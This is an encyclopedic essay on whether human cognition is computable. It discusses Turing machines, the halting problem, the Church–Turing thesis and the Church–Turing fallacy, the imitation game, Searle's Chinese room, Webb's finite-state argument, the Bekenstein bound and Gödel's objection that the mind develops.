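# Whether human cognition is computable: Turing-machine simulation, the Chinese room and free will

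## What "computable" means and what is being asked

Human cognition is computable if a computer with enough memory and time could do everything a human mind does. Whether one could is a question in the philosophy of mind and the theory of computation. The discussion usually concerns a Turing machine, an idealised computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. If a Turing machine could produce everything a person says and does, computers could in principle match any human performance, however much memory and time that took. People who doubt this appeal to physics, theorems of logic or free will. Others grant that a machine could match human behaviour but deny that it would understand anything.

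### Turing machines

A toy example gives the basic idea. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, imagined a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees once a second, a lever that can stop it, and a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. Call the positions q1, q2 and q3. The lever supplies the input, which is i0 when the wheel is free to turn and i1 when the lever holds it still. This table describes the whole machine:

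| Present position | Next position if the wheel is free (i0) | Next position if the lever holds it (i1) | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | q1 | off |
| q2 | q3 | q2 | off |
| q3 | q1 | q3 | on |

If the wheel starts at q1, turns freely for two seconds, is held for one and is then freed for another, it passes through q2, q3, q3 and q1, and the lamp is off, on, on and off. Anyone who has the table, the starting position and a record of the lever's positions can work out everything the machine will do, without knowing what the wheel is made of.

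The wheel has only three states and nothing to write on, so it cannot record how many turns it has made. A Turing machine also has finitely many internal states, but it adds a memory, an unlimited tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite stock. The machine scans one square at a time. It only follows its table, which takes the present state *q* and the scanned symbol *s* and gives three things: the symbol to leave on the square, a move (one square left, one square right, or none) and the next state.

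The first example machine in Turing's (1936) *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and goes back to the first. The skipped squares are for rough notes, which this machine doesn't use.

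A function is computable if some Turing machine, started with any input on its tape, eventually stops with the correct output there. For example, the function that gives the *n*th decimal digit of π (1, 4, 1, 5, 9 and so on) is computable. Since numbers can encode text, the definition also covers a function that takes everything said so far in a conversation and returns the next reply. The definition sets no limit on time or tape, so a function can be computable even if calculating it would take billions of years.

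### One machine that imitates the rest

Turing noticed that a machine's table is a string of symbols and can therefore be written on a tape. He wrote each line of a table in a standard form using seven characters, then replaced the characters with the digits 1 to 7, which gave every machine its own whole number. The number for the machine that prints 0101… has 47 digits and begins 3133253117. He then gave the full table for a universal machine. When its tape starts with the description of another machine, the universal machine looks up and follows the relevant line of that description at each step, and so prints the same sequence as the machine described.

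Ordinary computers work on this plan, which is why one device can run both a chess program and a payroll. In 1950 Turing concluded that a digital computer with enough storage and speed could mimic anything that, like the wheel, jumps between a finite number of distinct states. The imitation would be so good that a questioner could not tell the two apart. He estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had roughly 2 to the power 165,000 states, a number with about 50,000 digits. Nobody could write out a table of that size, but a short program can generate the lines as it needs them.

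As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) points out, Turing proved only that the universal machine can compute whatever any *Turing* machine can compute. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, overstated the result when he credited Turing with proving that it can compute whatever any computer of any design can compute. The theorem does not settle whether some other kind of device, or a brain, could do more.

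### What no program can do

Since every machine has its own whole number, the machines can be listed in order. Mathematicians call a collection countable when its members can be listed this way. Every computable function has at least one machine that computes it, so the computable functions are countable too.

The functions as a whole cannot be listed. Consider only those that answer 0 or 1 for every whole number, and suppose that some list *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃, … contained them all. Define a new function by *d*(*n*) = 1 − *f*ₙ(*n*). It differs from each *f*ₙ at *n*, so it is not on the list, and therefore no list can contain them all. Since Turing machines can be listed, nearly all functions cannot be calculated by any Turing machine.

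The computable sequences of 0s and 1s form a list, but no program can generate it. If one could, a machine could use the list to calculate *d*, which would then be computable and yet missing from a list of everything computable. Turing identified the obstacle in 1936. Many programs print a few digits and then never print another, so a machine generating the list would have to exclude them, and Turing proved that no machine can identify them all correctly.

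The best-known result of this kind is that no program can take any program *p* and any input *x* and always stop with the right answer to whether *p* halts on *x*. If there were such a program, *H*, we could use it to build another program, *q*. Given a program *p*, *q* runs *H* to find out whether *p* halts when its input is *p* itself. If the answer is yes, *q* goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, *q* stops. When given itself as input, *q* would then halt if and only if it does not halt. This is impossible, so *H* cannot exist.

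Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found no mention of halting in that paper, since Turing designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved that no machine can decide whether any given machine will ever print a given symbol, and that problem translates easily into the halting problem.

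The theorem rules out a single program that is right about every case. Many individual cases are easy, but others are as hard as unsolved problems in mathematics. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that prints one digit for each pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two) it finds. Knowing whether it ever stops printing digits would tell us whether there are infinitely many such pairs. The proof gives no reason to think that people can decide all the cases that a program cannot.

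### The clerk behind the machine

In 1936 a "computer" was a person, usually a clerk who did sums by fixed rules, and Turing's machine is an idealised model of that clerk. Logicians call the clerk's procedure an effective method. It has finitely many exact instructions and reaches its result in finitely many steps, and a person can carry it out with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by such a method. The converse also holds, because a person can always work through a Turing machine's table by hand.

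Turing argued for the thesis by asking what a clerk can do. The clerk can tell only finitely many symbols apart, because if there were infinitely many, some would differ by an arbitrarily small amount. He can take in only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance (nobody sees at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number), and he can shift his attention only a limited distance at each step. Only finitely many of his states of mind matter to the work. His next step depends on his state of mind and the symbols in front of him. So one can build a machine that has an internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind and scans as many squares as he does. An ordinary Turing machine can then do the same job by scanning those squares one at a time.

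Turing had a second version of the argument that avoids states of mind, which may look like the weak point of the first. In it, the clerk stops after every step and leaves a written note explaining how to go on. The note and the symbols on the paper together determine the next step.

Nobody has proved the thesis as a theorem, because "demands no insight" is not a mathematical notion, but the evidence for it is strong. Church had reached his own definition by a different route, and it picked out exactly the same functions, as did every later attempt. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that all the definitions could still share a systematic error. That is a fair objection, so the case for the thesis rests mainly on Turing's analysis of the clerk. Kurt Gödel, who had found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory, seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's version.

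The Church–Turing thesis covers only a small part of human life, and this limit is what matters most for the study of the mind. The thesis concerns what a person can calculate while following instructions exactly, like the clerk who, as Turing wrote in 1950, "has no authority to deviate" from the rules. It does not cover the person's conversation at other times, or what his neurons do while he calculates. The claim that physical systems in general yield only computable functions is called the physical Church–Turing thesis, and it needs support from physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the arguments that Church and Turing gave for their own thesis do not support the physical one.

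### The imitation game

When Turing turned from clerks to thinking in general, he proposed a conversational test called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he believed "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Because of universality, he could ask the new question about a single computer. With adequate storage, enough speed and a suitable program, could it play the game satisfactorily against a man?

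Turing granted that a machine might think very differently from us and play the imitation game badly. Failure would therefore prove little, and he was interested in what to conclude from success. But treating success as proof of thought is a philosophical step, and much of the later argument has been about that step.

### Four questions

At least four different questions go under the heading of whether the mind is computable.

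1. Can a machine match human behaviour? It would have to give the outputs that a person would give to the same inputs, or outputs that no observer could tell from them.
2. Can a computer simulate the brain, by calculating its successive states from a description of it?
3. Is thinking computing? Rescorla, in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, describes the view that the mind is itself a computational system, which philosophers also call computationalism.
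4. Would a simulation understand anything?

A yes to one of these questions often leaves the others open. A good enough simulation of a brain, connected to suitable senses and muscles, would behave like the brain's owner, so a yes to the second question implies a yes to the first. The reverse does not hold, because a program might produce the same replies by entirely different steps. Being able to simulate something also does not show that it computes. Meteorologists simulate hurricanes, for example, but few people conclude that hurricanes compute.

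In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the American philosopher John Searle distinguished three questions and answered each differently. The first is whether the mind is a program. Searle says no, rejecting what he calls strong AI, the claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind. He argues that a program deals only in the form of symbols, and that form alone does not supply meaning. His case rests on the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who follows a program for Chinese without understanding the language. The second question is whether a computer can simulate the brain's operations. Searle says yes, in the sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. The third is whether the brain is a digital computer, which he thinks has no clear sense. He holds that a physical process counts as computation only when somebody assigns symbols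 to its states, so no examination of the brain could discover computation there.

Other combinations of answers are possible. Searle points out that someone who agrees that a program is not enough for a mind may still hold that mental processes are computations, with meaning supplied from elsewhere. That person answers yes to the third question and no to the fourth.

Searle's yes to the second question is less secure than he makes it sound. He says it follows trivially from Church's thesis, because a digital computer can simulate anything that has a precise enough description as a set of steps. But Church and Turing meant the thesis to cover what a human clerk can calculate by following rules, and a sceptic would dispute that the brain has such a description. Turing's wheel has one only because we agree to ignore its positions between clicks. Strictly speaking, as Turing remarked, everything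 moves continuously. The second question is about brains and the laws of physics, so a yes needs empirical evidence about them.

Free will bears on all four. If some human choices don't follow from anything earlier, one may doubt that any program could produce them, and a simulation that calculates each state of the brain from the last would have nothing to calculate them from. One may also feel that deliberation cannot be computation, because a table that fixes every step leaves no room for making up one's mind. Or one may feel that something that is not free to accept or reject a thought cannot really understand it. These are separate objections, and a reply to one may not answer another.

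The obvious reply is to give the machine a die. In 1936 Turing had mentioned "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice, but he had put them aside. In 1950 he described computers with a random element, whose instructions include throwing a die and storing the result. People sometimes said that such a machine had free will, though Turing would not use the phrase himself. He added that an observer cannot normally tell it from a machine that takes its "choices" from the digits of π, which are computable. So if human conduct contains some randomness, that alone need not let an observer identify a machine in conversation. This helps with the question about behaviour but does not show that the machine has decided anything.

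## The argument that a Turing machine could reproduce human behaviour

Arguments that a computer could do whatever a person does tend to rest on the premises that people, or their brains, belong to some class of things and that a Turing machine can imitate everything in that class. The arguments differ in their description of the class and in their evidence that people belong to it.

### Turing's argument from universality

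In his 1951 radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains". He said that a computer can replace any machine that takes in data and later prints out results, though not a bulldozer or a telescope. One only has to program the computer to work out what the other machine would print and then print it. His argument, including the assumptions he acknowledged, runs as follows.

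1. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that takes in data and prints results, if that machine's behaviour is predictable by calculation.
2. A human brain is a machine of this kind, and its behaviour is predictable by calculation.
3. Some digital computer could have enough storage and speed for the calculation.
4. So a suitably programmed digital computer would behave like a brain.

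Premise 1 is the safest, because predicting a machine by calculation means following a step-by-step method, and according to the Church–Turing thesis a universal Turing machine can follow any such method.

None of this reasoning is about brains, so the argument depends on premise 2, which Turing did little to support. Brains take in and send out signals, so the restriction to data does not exclude them. It is harder to show that their behaviour can be predicted. Turing admitted that nobody knew how to do the calculation, and that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued from quantum indeterminacy that it was impossible even in theory.

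Another worry is that the brain may be chaotic. Piccinini (2007) points out in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that chaotic systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions that a computed approximation stays close to the real system only for a short time. If the brain is chaotic, a simulation of a particular woman's brain would soon drift away from what she actually does, but it could still behave as she might. Similarly, weather models cannot forecast a particular day months ahead, but the weather they generate for that day is realistic. To match her behaviour, the computer needs only to give replies she might have given, which is less than Turing's premise requires.

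Turing guessed that imitating a brain would take at least a hundred times the storage capacity of the Manchester computer. By his own estimate of that machine's capacity, this is about two megabytes. The computer would have to be larger but no more complicated, because the complexity of the brain would go into the program. He compared the programmer to someone on a desert island who wants to write a treatise on family life on Mars, but is short of paper and would not know what to write anyway. He fully agreed that nobody yet knew how to write the program, and thought this was the wisest reason to object to talk of "electronic brains".

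The universality theorem doesn't guarantee speed, since a universal machine may need a great many steps to imitate one step of another machine. In *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, Eliasmith (2002) imagines two machines that compute the same function, deciding whether an approaching object is friend or foe. One takes less than a second and the other nearly ten minutes, so if the object is a foe, the slow machine may never get to act on its answer. Eliasmith argues that a Turing machine's table completely describes a computation but omits much about the physical device that performs it, including how long it takes. This is a sound objection to inferring the same behaviour from the same function. It doesn't show that computers must be too slow to reproduce human behaviour, and Turing had listed speed as a separate assumption.

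Turing said in the talk that if some machine deserves to be called a brain, a computer programmed to imitate it "will also be a brain". This claims more than his argument supports, because his premises concern only what the machine prints. They support the weaker claim in his next sentence, that the computer would behave like a brain.

### Webb's argument from finitely many states

Turing simply assumed that the brain is predictable by calculation. In 1980 the philosopher Judson Webb set out conditions from which something similar would follow. In slightly simplified form, these are the four that Piccinini quotes:

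1. A person is capable of only finitely many internal states.
2. A person can tell apart only finitely many states of the surroundings.
3. Memory works as a function. The present internal state and the state of the surroundings together yield the next internal state.
4. People have a finite stock of elementary behaviours. The internal state and the surroundings together fix which one comes next, and everything a person does is a finite sequence of them.

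Webb wrote that refuting any one of these would show that a person is not a Turing machine. He seems to have believed all four.

Together, Webb's conditions describe a table like the one for Turing's wheel, with sights and sounds in place of the lever and actions in place of the lamp. Some actions change the surroundings. For example, a person can write down a symbol and read it later. Someone who meets these conditions and has an endless supply of paper is therefore a Turing machine with a very large table.

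Piccinini says that the argument needs two further premises:

5. The function in condition 4 that yields the next behaviour is computable.
6. A person goes through only finitely many internal states and elementary behaviours in a finite time.

Piccinini notes that premise 5 follows if conditions 1, 2 and 4 hold. There are then only finitely many cases, so a Turing machine can look up the right behaviour for each one in a table. The premise matters only if there are infinitely many possible states or surroundings. Premise 6 rules out a device that takes half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over its second, and so on. Such a device would complete infinitely many steps within a second, and could use them to find out whether any given program ever halts.

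Webb defended the first two conditions with Turing's analysis of the clerk, who can have only finitely many states of mind because otherwise some would be so alike that he would confuse them. Piccinini objects that this holds only for people who are calculating. A clerk must know which state he is in to get the sum right, and Turing required that a written note could replace each state. Someone listening to music or losing his temper does not need to identify his state, so it does no harm if two of his possible states are almost identical. Physicists ordinarily describe systems as having uncountably many states, neuroscientists describe nerve cells in the same way, and Turing's analysis does not show that people are an exception.

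Webb's support for condition 4 was even weaker. He found it hard to imagine that anything but mechanical organisms existed at the start of evolution, and Piccinini replies that this is hardly conclusive evidence.

Piccinini's objection leaves Webb's conditions unsupported but does not refute them. It also weakens the claim about behaviour less than it weakens computationalism, its main target. A computationalist wants to explain memory by computations in the brain, so it matters what states the brain has. Someone who only wants to match a person's typed conversation can treat two brain states as one if they always lead to the same keystrokes. Keyboards have finitely many keys, so only finitely many conversations are possible in a life of limited length, however many states the brain has, and even a lookup table could hold a reply for each.

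Webb's wording leaves doubters to find the false condition, and Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, also puts the burden of proof on them. He argues that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some aspect of cognition is not computable. No such argument is as widely accepted as the proof that the halting problem is not computable. Leaving physical limits aside, he concludes that there is no known logical reason why artificial intelligence should fail to match human intelligence. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have proved the opposite, but the lack of a disproof is not evidence that people meet Webb's conditions.

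### A physical limit on what a brain can hold

Webb remarked that his second condition would follow if physics allowed only finitely many states of the environment. He gave no reason to think that it does, as Piccinini complains, but a possible reason appeared a year later. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who was studying black holes, derived an upper limit on the entropy of an isolated system of a given size and energy. Physicists often use entropy as a measure of information. In bits, the limit is

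*I* ≤ 2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2),

where *R* is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, *E* is its total energy (including the energy equivalent of its mass), ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *c* is the speed of light.

*The Role of Relative Entropy in Quantum Information Theory* gives an informal argument that a system of limited size and energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. In quantum mechanics, a particle cannot have an exact position and an exact momentum at once. On a graph of position against momentum, each distinguishable state takes up a patch whose area is about Planck's constant. The system's size limits the range of positions and its energy limits the range of momenta, so the total area is finite and only finitely many patches fit into it.

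A brain with a mass of 1.5 kg has an energy, by *E* = *mc*², of about 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules. A sphere with a radius of 10 cm is large enough to enclose it. The limit is then

2π × 0.1 × (1.35 × 10¹⁷) / (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ × 3.00 × 10⁸ × 0.693) ≈ 3.9 × 10⁴² bits.

If the brain were a compact ball with a radius of 6.7 cm, the figure would be 2.6 × 10⁴². Either way, the number of distinguishable states is 2 raised to that power, which has roughly 10⁴² digits. *Genesis*, a physics paper, calculates a limit of 2.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits for a whole human body and adds that such figures are probably too high by a factor of at least 100. It also calculates that a 100 kg person can change state at most about 4 × 10⁵³ times a second, which would supply the sixth premise in the list above.

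One can now restate the argument without appealing to clerks.

1. A brain has a finite size and a finite energy.
2. Anything with a finite size and energy has finitely many distinguishable states, and goes through finitely many of them in a finite time.
3. What a person does depends only on the state of the brain and on the signals that reach it, which are subject to the same limit.
4. If a system has finitely many states, inputs and outputs, some Turing machine can follow its table.
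5. So some Turing machine could reproduce what a person does.

Physicists have several reservations about premise 2. According to *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021), it is unclear where the bound applies, because people often state it without saying which notion of entropy they mean. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) describes it as the only known limit on storage that does not depend on the material, but states it for systems in a space that is flat at great distances. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) adds that the bound depends on conjectures about quantum gravity, including one about the number of kinds of particle. If that number were unlimited, one could store any amount of information in a small box by choosing which kinds to put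 in it. These reservations have little to do with brains, which are far from being black holes and presumably hold much less information than the bound allows.

A different problem, as *Universe creation on a computer* argues, is that a limit on entropy may not limit the number of states. In quantum mechanics even the simplest system has a continuous range of states, although a measurement can reliably tell only two of them apart. So the bound at best limits the number of distinguishable states. That should be enough for matching behaviour, because an observer sees only outcomes. A Turing machine could use a table of the outcomes' probabilities, to any desired accuracy, but it would need a source of random numbers to choose between the outcomes.

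Premise 4 guarantees that a suitable machine exists but gives no way of finding it. A 1.5 kg cabbage satisfies much the same premises, so the argument cannot show that thinking is computing. Computers are subject to the same bound, and tracking every distinguishable state of a brain would take far more storage than people know how to build. A usable program would therefore have to leave out nearly all the physical detail. Premise 3 also assumes that the brain carries out all mental functions, which Gödel denied.

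### Gödel's objection that the mind develops

In a 1972 note, which Chen (2022) quotes in full in *Intuition and Ingenuity*, Gödel accused Turing of a philosophical error. He took Turing's 1936 analysis of the clerk as an attempt to show that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones, and wrote that Turing had disregarded the fact that "mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". As people use abstract terms, they understand them more precisely and become able to grasp new ones. The numbers of terms and of distinguishable states of mind may both be finite at any one stage. But there might be a systematic method for continuing this development, in which case both numbers could grow without limit and no finite table would cover them all.

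Gödel's example came from set theory, where mathematicians have proposed stronger and stronger "axioms of infinity", asserting that ever larger infinite collections exist. He thought that such axioms come from a deeper understanding of what a set is, which no rule for manipulating symbols could replace. He conceded that nobody understood this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure, and that developing a procedure people could carry out to produce a non-computable function would require a substantial advance in understanding the basic concepts of mathematics.

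In another version, which the logician Hao Wang published in 1974, Gödel named two assumptions that would make Turing's argument valid. The first is that there is no mind separate from matter. The second is that the brain works basically like a digital computer, or that physical laws have only limited precision in their observable consequences. Gödel thought this last claim practically certain, so he would probably not have objected to a physical argument about the brain. He rejected the first assumption as a prejudice of the time and expected science to refute it, perhaps by finding that there are too few nerve cells to do what the mind observably does. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, quotes him as telling Wang, "The brain is a computing machine connected with a spirit." On that view, a computer might imitate the brain and still not behave like the person, because the spirit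 would also affect the person's behaviour.

Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, defends Turing's paper by saying that Gödel misread its aim. Turing wanted to characterise mechanical calculation, and someone who carries out a mechanical procedure shouldn't need to gain any new understanding. Chen adds that Turing supposed only that finitely many states of mind need to be taken into account in a calculation, and never denied that there might be infinitely many. Both points seem right, but they do not help Webb, who applied the finiteness premise to all of mental life.

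Stephen Kleene called Gödel's idea "pie in the sky". He held that an effective method must be completely communicable before anyone starts to use it, which rules out a method that depends on future insights. Chen answers that Gödel accepted Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure and was asking whether people have effective procedures of another kind.

Wang replied, as Chen reports it, that growth in the number of the mind's states does not by itself show that the mind is not computable, because the stages of its development might be related in a computable way. A single computer that kept modifying itself could then match the mind at every stage. Webb made a related point about universal machines, which have a fixed number of internal states but can imitate machines with any number of them by writing more on the tape. The dispute then depends on whether more symbols can always substitute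 for a state in which someone understands an abstract concept. Gödel doubted that they can but gave no case in which they fail.

Copeland finds what he calls the multi-machine picture of mathematics in letters that Turing wrote to the mathematician Max Newman around 1940. Applied to minds, the picture is that each stage of a developing mind is equivalent to some Turing machine, and different stages are equivalent to different machines. Mathematicians use intuition to choose a suitable machine, and the rest of the work is mechanical. On this picture, Gödel is right that no fixed set of methods captures the mind, but the sequence of new methods may or may not be computable. Copeland asks whether it is computable for an idealised community with unlimited mathematicians, paper, ink and time, but he does not try to answer.

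If each stage of an actual person's development is equivalent to a Turing machine, and a life contains finitely many stages, then one machine can run through them all, because a program can include any finite list. The difficulty arises only for a mind that develops for ever.

### Discipline and initiative

Turing thought of the mind as something that develops. In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", he wrote that an infant's mind must acquire both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. By discipline he meant the capacity to follow instructions, which a universal machine has in full. But discipline, he wrote, "is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence". He called whatever else intelligence requires "initiative", and proposed to find out what it is in people and try to copy it in machines. Piccinini cites this passage to dispute the claim by Webb and others that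 Turing thought all mental processes follow effective procedures.

Turing suggested giving a machine initiative by teaching it, having it search for solutions, or adding a random element. It could then change its own instructions based on experience. *Can Digital Computers Think?* compares this kind of programming to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination. If Turing was right, a programmer would not need to know in advance everything that belongs in the Martian treatise.

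Random choices aside, a machine that rewrites its own instructions is still a Turing machine. The instructions are symbols on its tape, its fixed table specifies how to change them, and the teacher's lessons are further input. So if human initiative is a matter of learning and search, it gives no reason to think that a Turing machine could not reproduce human behaviour. Turing did not claim to know that initiative is a matter of learning and search. He said that the thinking process was still rather mysterious, and that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they think.

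## Whether behaviour that follows rules must be computable

Webb's argument needed six premises about people. Two much shorter arguments, on opposite sides, both go wrong, mostly because "rule" can mean several different things. The first is that human behaviour is computable because it is systematic, whatever is systematic follows rules, and a computer can follow any rules. The second is that people are not machines because nobody lives by a complete set of rules.

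### A rule that no computer can carry out

In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990) wrote that a standard digital computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time "can compute any rule-governed input-output function". They concluded that it could display any systematic pattern of responses to its surroundings. They derived this from the Church–Turing thesis, which they called Church's thesis, and from Turing's theorem about universal machines.

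Neither result is about rule-governed functions in general. The halting function, for example, gives 1 if a program eventually stops on a certain input and 0 if it runs for ever. This rule covers every program and input without requiring any judgement, yet no Turing machine can compute the function. As Piccinini says, there is a clear sense in which the halting function is both rule-governed and systematic, so the Churchlands' claim is false as it stands.

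Church's thesis concerns only rules that come with a method for finding the right answer. The rule for long multiplication gives such a method, but the rule for the halting function only specifies what the right answer is. In 1939 the logicians David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the word "rule-governed" (*regelrecht* in German) an exact meaning along these lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they called a calculation rule-governed if one can derive each value of the function step by step in a simple calculus of equations, largely by substituting equals for equals. This definition, like others, turned out to agree with Turing's. If the Churchlands meant "rule-governed" in this sense, they were right about computers, but they would have had to show that human behaviour is also rule-governed in this sense, not just that it is systematic.

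They then said that a suitable program should be able to pass Turing's test. They admitted that nobody knew which function would produce a conscious person's replies, but said a computer could calculate it, "whatever that (presumably effective) function might be". A function is effective if a rote procedure can calculate it, so everything they concluded about people depends on the assumption that such a procedure exists for this function. In a 1983 paper, they had assumed "with some safety" that what the mind-brain does is computable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this seemed safe to them because they thought it meant only that people respond systematically.

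Their presumption may still be true, since a lookup table could cover the finitely many conversations possible in one life. But that argument relies on the shortness of life and would work just as well if people followed no rules.

### The Church–Turing fallacy

In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, the philosopher Copeland gave the name "Church–Turing fallacy" to the mistake of thinking that the Church–Turing thesis, or some theorem of Church's or Turing's, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. The thesis guarantees only that a Turing machine can do what a clerk can do with paper, pencil and exact instructions.

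One of Copeland's main examples is Searle's remark that it "follows trivially" from Church's thesis that a computer can simulate the brain. Copeland replies with a machine that Turing described in his 1938 doctoral thesis, a Turing machine with one extra operation. The machine writes a question on its tape between two markers and enters a special state. A black box, which Turing called an oracle, then puts it into one state for yes or another for no. Suppose the questions are about whether programs halt, and the oracle is always right. The machine still follows a finite program one step at a time, and we can describe each step exactly, but no Turing machine can simulate it.

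Turing never explained how an oracle might work, and nobody knows how to build one. But even an imaginary counterexample shows that Searle's conclusion does not follow trivially. To reach it, he would need the further premise that computable functions describe what goes on in brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether a completed neuroscience would confirm that premise.

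Piccinini traces the fallacy back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of idealised nerve cells that either fire or do not. Von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), thought their work proved that a finite network of such cells can produce any behaviour that someone can "completely and unambiguously" put into words. The halting function is again a counterexample, since one sentence describes it completely and unambiguously. If von Neumann meant that the words must amount to a procedure, his statement is much more plausible, but it no longer gives a reason to think that brains follow procedures. Piccinini notes that a sound version of the argument would have to assume that the brain computes, which is what von Neumann was trying to establish.

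Von Neumann acknowledged that he was treating the cells as black boxes, assuming that they give definite responses to definite stimuli. He also doubted how far descriptions in words could go. People can recognise indefinitely many kinds of similarity between shapes, and he suspected that the simplest complete description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain. If so, a network could have the ability even though nobody could write a rule for it shorter than the network.

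### Dennett's argument against little men in the head

Dennett tried to close the gap in 1978 with a premise about psychology. Suppose a theory explains how people recognise faces by saying that a component of the mind looks at the image from the eyes and recognises the face. This explains nothing, because the component has the ability that needed explaining. Philosophers call such a component a homunculus, or little man. A theory can use homunculi for a while if it later breaks each one down into stupider and stupider ones, until the parts that remain have no intelligence. Dennett's argument, which Piccinini quotes at length, goes roughly like this.

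1. An adequate psychology explains the mind by means of basic parts whose tasks take no intelligence.
2. A task that takes no intelligence is one that "any fool can do" by following a procedure.
3. By the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can do anything of that sort.
4. So a Turing machine can do whatever an adequate psychology describes the mind as doing.

Dennett acknowledged that he could not prove the Church–Turing thesis, or that a complete and adequate psychology is possible, but he found both very reasonable.

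Piccinini thinks the argument works against some opponents. If a psychologist explained mathematical discovery by a procedure that no machine can follow, of the kind Gödel had in mind, and could not tell anyone how to carry it out, Dennett could rightly complain that the procedure is a homunculus. But Piccinini disputes premise 2, because something can lack intelligence without following a procedure. Stomachs, for example, are unintelligent but do not compute, and the Church–Turing thesis does not apply to them. One can explain how a stomach works by listing its parts, what each does and how they fit together. A psychologist could explain memory in the same way, without homunculi or procedures. Piccinini points out that Fred Attneave had already banned homunculi from psychology in 1961 without mentioning effective procedures or the thesis.

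Radioactive decay widens the gap in premise 2. A radium atom needs no intelligence to decay, but if the moment of decay is random, as quantum mechanics implies, no procedure can give that moment in advance. So a part can have no intelligence and still do something uncomputable. Dennett might answer that the basic parts of a mind are cells and molecules, whose behaviour scientists can calculate well enough for any practical purpose. That may well be true, but the reason for believing it comes from physics and biology, not from the ban on homunculi.

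### The argument that people follow no complete set of rules

The opposite argument was familiar by 1950, when Turing replied to it as the "argument from informality of behaviour". It starts from the premise that nobody can write rules that tell a person what to do in every possible situation. One might have a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but it doesn't cover a fault that makes both appear together. Perhaps it is safest to stop, but that decision may cause some new difficulty later. Turing agreed that it seems impossible to provide for every eventuality, even with traffic lights.

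He then reconstructed the argument, admitting that he might not be doing it justice and that perhaps nobody put it quite this way.

1. If each person had a definite set of rules of conduct for regulating his life, he would be no better than a machine.
2. There are no such rules.
3. So people are not machines.

This argument is invalid. If Rex is a spaniel then Rex is a dog, but it does not follow that if Rex isn't a spaniel, he isn't a dog. Turing called the mistake an undistributed middle, though it is usually called denying the antecedent. The first premise allows for machines that have no rules of conduct, such as alarm clocks.

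Turing suspected that people overlook the mistake because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct, in his sense, are precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing thought that anything regulated by laws of behaviour is some sort of machine, and also that any such machine is regulated by laws of behaviour. The argument becomes valid if it is restated in terms of laws of behaviour, with the second of these claims as its first premise. If no complete set of laws regulates what people do, then people are not machines of this sort.

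The other premise is now harder to defend, because we cannot rule out complete laws of behaviour as easily as we can rule out a complete list of precepts for living. We look for such laws by scientific observation, and Turing could think of no circumstances in which we could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

Turing also added, in brackets, that a thing regulated by laws of behaviour need not be a discrete-state machine like the wheel in his example. So he did not make the assumption the Churchlands in effect made forty years later, that whatever obeys laws is computable. His reply shows that the absence of rules of conduct is no evidence against mechanism, but it leaves open whether a computer could imitate the mechanism.

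### Turing's wager

Turing argued that a failed search for laws proves little, using an example where the laws certainly exist. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried. If observation were sure to reveal laws wherever they exist, it should reveal this machine's laws within a reasonable time, "say a thousand years", but Turing did not think it would.

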